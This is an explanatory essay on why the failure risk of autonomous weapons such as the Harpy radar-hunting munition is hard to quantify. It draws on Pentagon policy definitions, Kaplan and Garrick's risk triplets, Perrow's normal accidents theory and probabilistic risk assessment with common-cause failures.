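# Why the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Failures Is Hard to Quantify

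## What a risk figure for an autonomous weapon would have to say

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Armed forces have owned a few kinds for decades. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars. A crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, scanning for radar signals, and when it detects one of the right type, it dives on the transmitter and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

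An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target. Officials who approve these weapons, soldiers who work near them and people who live where armies use them would all benefit from a figure for how often this will happen and how much harm it will do. People disagree about whether anyone can produce one on grounds that all these groups would have to accept. Part of the difficulty is that people ask for the figure before deciding what it should measure.

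### The weapon and the failure

The best-known official definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under this policy, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even when an operator is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only a single target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of target does not count as a specific group, so the Harpy, which targets enemy radars as a type, is autonomous.

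Because of the word "intended", two identical machines can fall into different categories if their owners plan to use them differently. A count of accidents "with autonomous weapons" therefore depends on whose machines it includes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, goes further and complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense includes excessive collateral damage, so a strike that hits the right tank but kills far too many bystanders also counts. The directive defines failure more broadly, with causes that range from coding errors and jamming to human error and situations nobody foresaw. If a Harpy's engine stops and the munition drops into the sea, it has failed without causing an unintended engagement.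 A Harpy that dives on a civilian radar because its signal resembles a military one has caused an unintended engagement, even though every component may have worked perfectly.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) counts it as a failure whenever a system stops behaving as its operator intended, whether or not any part has broken. His reason is that automated systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, even when it doesn't suit the situation. He calls the harm a system could do before anyone can correct it its damage potential. His definition of failure seems right for a risk figure because it includes the case of the civilian radar, which a maintenance log would not record.

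The directive dates from 2012, but the wording above is from January 2023 and may since have been replaced. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That deadline passed in early September. The memorandum also orders a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress could also widen the policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House defence bill that would extend it to software that recommends targets to human planners. Anyone calculating a risk figure would also have to decide whether a bad recommendation that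 a human then approves belongs in the same count as a Harpy's mistake.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers often define risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, starts from that version. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found the multiplication misleading. The two men were consultants who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, and they proposed that a risk is the full set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole collection of these triplets:

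R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Multiplying the probability of an accident by its death toll hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. If weapon A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and weapon B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand, both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. Over thirty years of service, A has a 96 percent chance of at least one accident, after which its owners will investigate, pay compensation and probably repair something. B has a 99.7 percent chance of retiring without an accident and with its flaw undiscovered. If B does have an accident, a thousand people will die at once, perhaps in a neighbouring country during a crisis.

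A real weapon would have many scenarios. An equally invented list for a radar-hunting munition, counted per 100,000 missions, might begin like this:

| What can happen | How often | Deaths each time | How often at least this many die |
|---|---|---|---|
| It dives on a civilian weather radar | 100 | 1 | 111 |
| It dives on a friendly air-defence crew | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| It dives on the radar of a passenger ship | 1 | 200 | 1 |

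Each entry in the last column is the sum of the second column from the bottom row up to that row. Plotting these sums against the number of deaths gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve, and they treat the curve itself as the risk. The curve's average, here 350 deaths per 100,000 missions, is only a summary. The passenger ship accounts for more than half of that average. This is a mild case of heavy-tailed harm, in which rare and very large events account for much of the total. There would also be less evidence for the passenger ship row than for any other.

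Critics of an American reactor study of the 1970s objected that any list of accident scenarios leaves some out, and those were the ones that worried them. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row for "everything else". They argued that its frequency can be estimated like any other, because there is always one piece of evidence about it, which is that nothing of the kind has happened yet. They also pointed out that every alternative has unlisted scenarios too, so the gap alone is not a reason against building something. This second reply carries over to weapons fairly well, since human gunners also kill the wrong people in ways nobody foresaw. The first reply is weaker here, because the absence of such an accident is much better evidence after many years of operation than in a weapon's first month. It also doesn't indicate how many people the unlisted accident would kill.

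### Frequency and degree of belief

The phrase "how likely" covers two quantities. A frequency is how often an event happens per unit of exposure, such as per hour or per engagement. A degree of belief is a probability that expresses how confident a person is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two centuries of argument about probability came largely from using one word for both. They connected the two with the example of a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has of drawing 632 or lower, and the same person can use that scale for a horse race that will happen only once.

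The useful combination is a degree of belief about a frequency, and a single number can hide it. Take an old design that, after enormous use, has a well-established rate of 1 unintended engagement per 1,000. Take also a new design about which engineers are unsure: they give a 1 in 10 chance that it contains a flaw, in which case it will go wrong once per 100 engagements, and otherwise they expect it never to go wrong. To get the probability for the next engagement, weight each possible frequency by the belief in it:

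(1/10 × 1/100) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/1,000

Both designs have the same risk figure. But over 1,000 engagements, the old design has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one unintended engagement, and it would probably not cause many more than one. The new design has a 90 percent chance of causing none and a 10 percent chance of causing around ten.

The old design's record is uncertain because of chance variation, and no amount of study will let its owners predict which engagement will go wrong. Most of the uncertainty about the new design comes from lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. Three hundred trial engagements without a mishap would lower the probability the engineers assign to the flaw from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 180, provided the trials resembled real use. Kaplan and Garrick's final definition of risk accounts for this lack of knowledge by replacing the single curve with a family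 of curves. An assessor can then say that she is 90 percent confident that accidents of a given size happen no more often than a stated rate.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. By risk he meant cases where people can work out the probabilities, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used uncertainty for situations with no group of similar cases to count. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability still applied in those situations, because they saw it as the tool for people who are short of data. Their view is compatible with Knight's point. Anyone can state a degree of belief about a new weapon, and even bet on it, but without a group of similar cases there may be nothing that obliges anyone else to share that belief.

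### Similar to what?

Kaplan and Garrick worked through the example of a power plant turbine that sometimes shuts down unexpectedly. To estimate how often it does, they would use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, to combine general engineering knowledge, the plant's own history and the history of plants they call "similar", in quotation marks.

A reference class is the group of past cases taken as comparable to the one being judged, and a new weapon belongs to many such classes. A new radar-hunting munition that uses machine-learned image recognition could be grouped with older radar-hunting munitions, other image-recognising weapons, its manufacturer's other products, or other systems in their first year of service. Suppose that older radar-hunting munitions had 2 unintended engagements in 10,000 missions and image-recognising weapons had 30 in 3,000. The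 first class suggests a rate of 1 in 5,000 and the second 1 in 100, a fifty-fold difference even if both counts are correct. Narrowing the class to weapons more like the new one does not resolve the difference, because each step leaves fewer cases, until the class contains only the new weapon, which has no record. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

As a partial remedy, Kaplan and Garrick suggest measuring how much the plants in a population differ from one another and using that spread as the starting point for a new plant. This at least makes the estimate wide enough to reflect the uncertainty, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the population. A Department of Defense directive bears on that decision, though it was written for another purpose. It requires fresh senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets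 or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. This is a good list of the changes that should make people stop trusting an old record, but the directive doesn't define "substantially".

In one sense, a risk figure is "objective" if the data alone determine it. A count from finished trials comes close, but applying it to the next weapon requires choosing a reference class, and the data do not determine which one to use.

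A risk figure can also mean a number that competent assessors agree on. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, Kaplan and Garrick defend a version of this idea, arguing that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. In their example, somebody has put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would say that reaching in isn't risky, and people who know about the snake would say that it is, though neither has made an error of reasoning. Much information about autonomous weapons is likewise hidden from some assessors. DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. Even assessors with the same information need an agreed way to turn imprecise engineering knowledge into a starting probability, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to do this.

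An official might also call a figure objective because it comes from a public procedure, with fixed tests and a fixed scoring rule, that gives any laboratory the same result. This kind of objectivity is the easiest to achieve, but it guarantees only repeatability. If all the tests take place in clear weather, every laboratory will report the same overly favorable figure. If others *must* accept the figure, the sense of "objective" that matters seems to be that informed assessors agree on it. Data and procedures are ways to reach that agreement.

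### Per what?

Even if the assessors agree on a rate of 1 unintended engagement per 10,000 engagements, a defence minister also needs to know the exposure to estimate how many accidents to expect. Exposure is the number of hours, missions or engagements in which a failure could happen, and it is the denominator of any failure rate.

A fleet of 200 armed drones in which each makes 50 attacks a year produces 10,000 engagements per fleet-year. The minister should expect one unintended engagement a year on average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is

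1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent

In a quiet year with two attacks per drone, there are 400 engagements, and the chance of an unintended one drops to about 4 percent. In a year of large-scale war, 2,000 drones making 500 attacks each would carry out a million engagements, of which a hundred, on average, would be unintended. The rate per engagement is the same in both cases, but the expected frequency of unintended engagements rises from once in 25 years to about twice a week.

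The conversion assumes that every engagement carries the same chance of going wrong, but that chance varies with the conditions of use. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 over open sea and 1 in 1,000 near civilian traffic, a fleet that spends nine tenths of its engagements at sea has an overall rate of about 1 in 9,200. If the proportions are reversed, the overall rate is about 1 in 1,100. For some weapons, the engagement is the wrong unit. An air-defence battery may be switched on for months without firing, and every friendly aircraft that flies past is an opportunity for a mistake.

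A meaningful risk figure would need many details. It might state, with 90 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks kills a civilian or a friendly soldier when trained crews use a specific software version against vehicles in open country while the enemy is jamming. If any of those details is missing, two people can accept the figure but expect quite different numbers of deaths.

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons contains no such figure, though it makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Kaplan and Garrick's reasoning implies that a number alone could not settle which levels are acceptable, since people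 accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it and in comparison with their other options.

The exposure is likely to grow. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new combatant command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, though not all of them will be autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, had written to Hegseth in June about the rewriting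 of the directive. He worried that a rushed revision would compress testing and put American and allied troops at risk from their own side's weapons, and he asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent that.

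## What accident theory says about predicting failures in complex systems

Gallego's worry about compressed testing makes sense if more testing would find the faults that matter. The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that for some technologies no amount of care would find them all. In *Normal accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) argued that certain systems will sooner or later have accidents that their designers could not have foreseen. Much of the writing about accidents with autonomous weapons starts from this argument, and people often cite it as the reason nobody can quantify the risk.

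### Complexity and coupling

Perrow begins with the fact that the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings of a large technical system all fail now and then. Most of these failures are small, and engineers install backups and alarms to catch them. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody planned for. Whether such a combination causes a disaster depends on two properties of the system.

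One is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways the operators cannot see or understand at the time. Parts may interact this way because they share a power supply or stand next to each other. On an assembly line, a jam stops the work behind it and everyone can see why. In a chemical plant, where waste heat from one stage warms another, a fault may first show up in a seemingly unrelated place.

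The other is tight coupling, or a lack of slack. Each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order, and there is only one way to get the job done. If something goes wrong, the operators have only the safeguards planned beforehand and little time to improvise.

Neither complexity nor tight coupling is enough by itself to produce what Perrow called a normal accident, or system accident. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives the examples of a dam and a university. A dam is tightly coupled, so a break in one part brings down others, but people can understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but somebody can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Its complexity leaves the operators in a situation they don't understand, and because of tight coupling the situation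 gets worse before they can work it out.

His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Scharre retells it step by step:

1. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that supplied the reactor with cooling water.
2. Emergency pumps started automatically, but somebody had left a valve on their line closed. A light on the control panel showed this, and a repair tag for other equipment was hanging over the light.
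3. The reactor overheated and its control rods dropped in, which stopped the chain reaction. The core kept giving off heat, however, and the pressure rose.
4. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as it should have, and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too, so the operators thought it had closed.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators did not discover the closed valve for eight minutes or the stuck one for two hours and twenty minutes, while cooling water kept escaping. They also cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to, which made things worse. Over half the core melted. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost a billion dollars.

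Perrow counted four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. A diligent analyst in 1978 could therefore have found data on most of the individual failures, but no record of all four happening together.

### From combinations to numbers

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) points out that a system with millions of interacting parts allows billions of possible coincidences. Each is too improbable for engineers to spend time on, but with so many of them, one will probably happen eventually. There are no warning signs to look for, because before the accident a stuck valve or a misplaced tag looks like any of the countless minor irregularities in a plant that is working normally.

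An estimate of accident risk can depend heavily on what fraction of fault combinations are dangerous, which nobody knows. Suppose a hypothetical machine can develop 1,000 different minor faults. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them, far too many to examine. Suppose also that any given set of four has a one in a million chance of occurring together in a year. If one set in a million is dangerous, there are about 41,000 dangerous sets, and the machine will have an accident roughly once in 24 years. If one set in 100 million is dangerous, it will have one roughly every 2,400 years. Testing sets at random would hardly help, since even in the first case it would take about a million trials to find a single dangerous one.

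If people cannot list the dangerous combinations, they cannot add up the combinations' probabilities. This is a serious objection to any figure an analyst builds from a list of scenarios. It also applies to the "everything else" row that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to add to such lists.

Perrow's argument seems to me to rule out one way to estimate the probability of failure and to make the other, counting failures over long experience, more valuable. Knight's fire insurers don't know which house will burn down next, or how, but they can predict the number of fires in a city quite well. Likewise, if a thousand identical reactors ran for a century, anyone could count the meltdowns without understanding any of them.

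Estimating a failure rate from experience also requires data on the cases where nothing went wrong. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Without counting those plants, nobody can calculate how often the conditions lead to an accident, however thorough the accident reports are.

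### Radar hunters

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016. He concluded that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period, and that their rate "often cannot be predicted accurately in advance".

Part of his case is about software. He reports that the industry average is 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless until particular circumstances trigger them. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The date line was a known feature of the route, but testing had not revealed how the software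 would behave when the aircraft crossed it.

Weapons in war also face an enemy who is trying to cause accidents, which Perrow's reactors did not. Downer's coincidences are improbable because they happen by chance, but an enemy who discovers that a certain false signal, sent at a certain moment, confuses a weapon can send it every time. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, accepted that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who adapts.

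That same year, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, drew on the same theory in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper adds that machine learning creates new sources of hidden interactions. A trained neural network's behaviour depends on many internal parameters that even its operators cannot fully interpret, and at the time nobody could formally prove what such a system would do. The paper also questions the usual remedies. Backups add parts that can interact with the rest of the system, and human supervisors may trust the machine too much or have no clear idea what it is doing when they need to intervene.

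UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. I doubt that all of them are highly complex. A Harpy, with one seeker and one warhead, is fairly simple compared with a nuclear plant. But no autonomous weapon pauses for a person to approve the particular target. In Perrow's terms, that pause is slack, and removing it tightens the coupling even when the weapon itself is simple.

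Scharre's account of what determines a weapon's damage potential may be more useful. He says it depends on the weapon's armament, the kind of target it attacks, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to step in and correct it. He compares four radar-hunting weapons, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

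| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | Room to search | What the fault could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About four and a half minutes of flight and a narrow field of view | One wrong target close to the intended one, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One wrong target anywhere in the area, with other Harpies perhaps already in the air and beyond recall |
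| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, who approves each target | A wide area for the drone, but a narrow one for each missile | One stray missile, after which the controller can refuse further attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | 8 to 24 hours, perhaps over thousands of miles | One wrong target after another until the missiles run out |

The seeker is equally bad in every row. The rows differ in how many objects it examines and how often it can repeat a mistake, and an analyst can learn much of this from a specification sheet without knowing the failure rate. For example, an autonomous drone that carries four missiles can make at most four mistaken attacks per sortie. This limits the size of a failure, although its frequency remains unknown.

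The bound covers only the direct harm from one drone. A software fault would probably be present in every drone of the type, and other people may react to what a drone does. Scharre notes that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can get it back, whereas a commander might send a recoverable drone to patrol during a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight. If that drone fired its four missiles by mistake, people's reactions could cause much more damage than the missiles themselves.

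### Careful crews and better designs

In response to Perrow's pessimism, a group of researchers, several of them at Berkeley, developed what became known as high reliability theory by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres, they found people who thought constantly about what might fail, distrusted simple explanations and let whoever knew most about a problem take charge of it. The US Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines have excellent safety records. If the crews' habits explain those records, accident rates depend on the organisation as much as on the machine, and another navy that bought the same ships could not assume the same rate.

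It is unclear how much of this would apply to autonomous weapons. A submarine's crew lives alongside its reactor and can respond to an odd noise, whereas a Harpy's crew is somewhere else. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators will be enough for weapons that work largely out of their sight. The carrier studies also took place in peacetime. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that a carrier in peacetime has many ways to delay or divert an aircraft, so it may not have been tightly coupled.

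In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, high reliability theory explained them less well. The organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and the pressure to get things done took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backups may do more harm than good.

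Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's book, but observe that a reader could take the same near misses as evidence of good luck or of good defences. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Estimating a probability from his cases would require knowing how likely each near miss was to end in a detonation, and nobody can determine that from the files.

Perrow ranked whole industries by complexity and coupling, but Leveson, an engineer, and her co-authors object that his ranking does not match the industries' accident records. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous corner of his chart, yet they have had remarkably few accidents of the kind people fear, while mining, which ranks low, has killed a great many people. They also cite chemical plants as a low-ranked industry with many accidents, which seems unfair, since Perrow's chart puts them in the dangerous corner. In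 a footnote, Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his explanation of those accidents partly circular.

More broadly, Leveson and colleagues argue that designers often choose how tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller's mistake doesn't have to cause a collision. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits, but backups are among the least effective ways to make something safe. Removing the hazard usually works better and costs less. For a radar-hunting drone, this could mean carrying less fuel or fewer missiles, or having a person approve each target. Such measures can make a weapon safer even if nobody ever learns how dangerous it was without them.

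In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) traces failures to the years before a weapon reaches its users. He blames the waterfall method of software development, in which contractors fix the requirements, then write the program, and let soldiers try it only near the end. By then, a confusing display or a hidden flaw is too expensive to fix. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in the software of a Patriot air-defence battery built up over many hours of continuous use. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to leave the computer on for so long. Ding denies that this was a normal accident, since people understood the cause in advance.

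Ding contrasts these cases with the planning software for the 2021 Kabul evacuation, which an Air Force team had developed with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours. Ding admits that this was a single mission, and that a failure there would have mattered less than a failure in a weapon. His other three main cases are all accidents, so they can't show how many systems were developed through the same waterfall process and never hurt anyone. He does argue plausibly that many military accidents come from faults somebody already knew about. That would help anyone trying to estimate the risk, provided the people who know about the faults tell the assessor.

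### What airliners have that weapons lack

Airliners are a puzzle for the view that complex machines are unpredictable. They have millions of parts, and regulators demand a level of reliability that no test programme could run long enough to demonstrate. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that the official method, which combines component tests with calculations about backups, cannot in principle justify confidence in that level of reliability. Yet airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer develops the same puzzle in his book *Rational Accidents*.

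Downer's solution is that the aviation industry's knowledge comes from aircraft in service. Manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft, which fly for a huge number of hours. Investigators learn from the failures, and most of what they learn still applies to each new model because its design differs only modestly from the last, a condition Downer calls design stability. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to meet these conditions, so he thinks the success of airliners is no reason to trust the figures for reactors.

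In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant fell to her death. Engineers had believed, from decades of research, that a crack could not become dangerously long between inspections. They had not realised that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable belief that happens to be false. It did not require an elaborate coincidence. He argues that such accidents are more likely in innovative designs and tend to recur until people correct the belief. A new weapon with machine-learned vision seems to carry the same danger.

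Weapons whose software changes often fall short of Downer's standard. Suppose the fleet from the previous section, with 200 drones that each make 50 attacks a year, gets new software every three months. Each version then takes part in 2,500 engagements. If the true rate of unintended engagements is 1 in 10,000, 78 percent of versions will go out of use without causing one. If the rate is ten times higher, 8 percent still will. A clean record for one version is therefore weak evidence that the rate is better than 1 in 10,000. In a large war, evidence would accumulate much faster, but some of it would come from unintended engagements that had already harmed people.

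Not every update makes a weapon's earlier record irrelevant. A correction to the radio probably leaves the targeting unchanged, so an assessor could reasonably keep using the old record. But that assumption needs some checking, because the trouble at Three Mile Island began when moisture from one system shut down another, unrelated system. Retraining an image recogniser is worse, since it can change how the weapon responds to objects the retraining wasn't meant to affect.

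This puts Ding's advice and Downer's in some tension. Ding wants programmers to respond quickly to soldiers' complaints, and the attack on the Dhahran barracks is a strong argument for doing so. But every quick repair makes the system slightly different from the one that produced the record. I suspect both men are right, and that frequent updates can lower a weapon's accident rate while making the rate harder to know.

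### How often is "inevitable"?

Perrow wrote that the word "normal" in the title *Normal Accidents* is "not a statement of frequency". He gave the example of death, which is normal even though each person dies only once. He regarded system accidents as rare and thought that preventable failures of single components were vastly more common. In his view, even Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not true system accidents.

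Accident theory's claim that failures are inevitable does not establish how likely they are during a weapon's service life. A weapon with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year will eventually have one if it stays in service forever, and so will a weapon with a 1 in a million chance. Over thirty years, however, their chances of a disaster are about 3 percent and 0.003 percent, so a minister might reject the first weapon and accept the second.

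The word also applies only if the danger doesn't fade. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is only about 2 percent. Risk can fall in something like this way, since Perrow says that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled became less so over time. He also admitted that the year 2000 computer problem had surprised him and others. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and the world proved less tightly coupled than they had supposed. Widespread repairs beforehand were much of the reason, but the episode still suggests that even experts on coupling can misjudge it.

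Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system runs without a normal accident, one could still happen later. Whether a disaster counts as a normal accident also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Experts disagree about whether the 2003 Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft were normal accidents. Scharre classes them as such, while Ding replies that operators and pilots already knew about most of the faults. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology because, although it may be a truism, they say society does not act as if it accepts it.

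A more modest version of the theory can be tested. It predicts that among plants that do similar work with similar materials, the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more accidents. This comparison also answers Leveson's objection to comparing bakeries with refineries. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. Nobody seems to have done the same for weapons. A buyer could use such a study to judge which of two drones is more likely to fail unexpectedly, but would still need a record of use to estimate how often.

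## Why calculating a probability from a system's parts goes wrong

A new weapon has no record of use, but many of its parts do. Its motor and radio may have been used in older aircraft for years, and its makers can test a seeker thousands of times in a laboratory. Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure probabilities of the parts to calculate the probability of an accident for the whole system. The nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1970s because it had to estimate the chance of an accident that it hoped would never happen, and a defence ministry with a new autonomous weapon is in a similar position.

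### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to its possible causes.

Suppose a radar-hunting drone has picked up the radar of a passenger ship. It has three safeguards: software that compares the signal with a library of military radars, a map of areas where it must not attack, and an operator who can call off the dive. Suppose also that each safeguard fails once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when it ought to stop an attack. The drone hits the ship only if all three fail, so the analyst multiplies along that branch of the event tree:

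1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

A fault tree shows how the operator's 1 in 100 chance of failing to call off an attack might arise. Out of 1,000 attempts, enemy jamming might block the radio link in 4, a confusing display might mislead the operator in 4, and the operator might be busy with another drone in 2. Any one of these is enough to make the attempt fail, so the analyst adds them and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If a drone comes across a passenger ship on one mission in ten, the two trees together predict one attack on such a ship per 10 million missions.

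The multiplication is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and these probably don't. The drone finds its place on the map by satellite navigation, and an enemy who jams the radio link may jam the satellite signals too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several components fail together because they share a flaw or a condition. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures hits all of them at once. If the share is 5 percent, the calculation becomes

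(0.05 × 1/100) + (0.95 × 1/100)³ ≈ 1/2,000

The risk is now 500 times higher, although each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before. Once two safeguards have failed, the third fails about 85 percent of the time, because the likeliest reason for two failures is a cause that disables all three. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality makes little difference:

| Share of failures in common | All three safeguards fail | All four fail |
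|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The calculated probability depends almost entirely on the share of failures that the safeguards have in common, which nobody knows for a new weapon. Building the safeguards separately helps less than one might expect. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis of the same data estimated that a majority vote among three versions would still be five to nine times more reliable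 than one version alone, a much smaller gain than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Two image recognisers that learned from the same photographs may well share even more of their mistakes.

The operator's figure is no more certain. In safety rules for a test centre in Tennessee, the Department of the Air Force (2026) puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. Even if all the safeguards were independent, that range alone would make the result for the drone vary from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000.

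### The reactor study and the record

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered with their row for "everything else". A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, used event trees and fault trees for two American reactors to calculate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once in 200 years for a country with 100 reactors. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

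The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

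One accident so soon afterwards proves little about a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but the record is now much longer. By March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, the expected number of core melts in that time was about 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 3 percent. There had been three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

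Whether the accident record contradicts the 1975 estimate depends on how the accidents are counted. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima gives five meltdowns in all, and under the 1975 estimate the chance of at least five independent meltdowns was less than 1 in 1,000. But the three at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami flooded the backup power supplies. Counting Fukushima as one accident and leaving out Chernobyl, whose design was very different from the two that Rasmussen's team studied, gives two accidents. The chance of that was about 15 percent, which makes the 1975 estimate look only a little optimistic. In 2016 the physicist Suvrat Raju compared the industry's calculated accident rates with the record more formally. He concluded that the record rules out the calculations with very high confidence, even if safety standards differed between regions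 and improved over time. Many later calculations gave lower rates than the 1975 study, which made them harder to reconcile with the same accidents.

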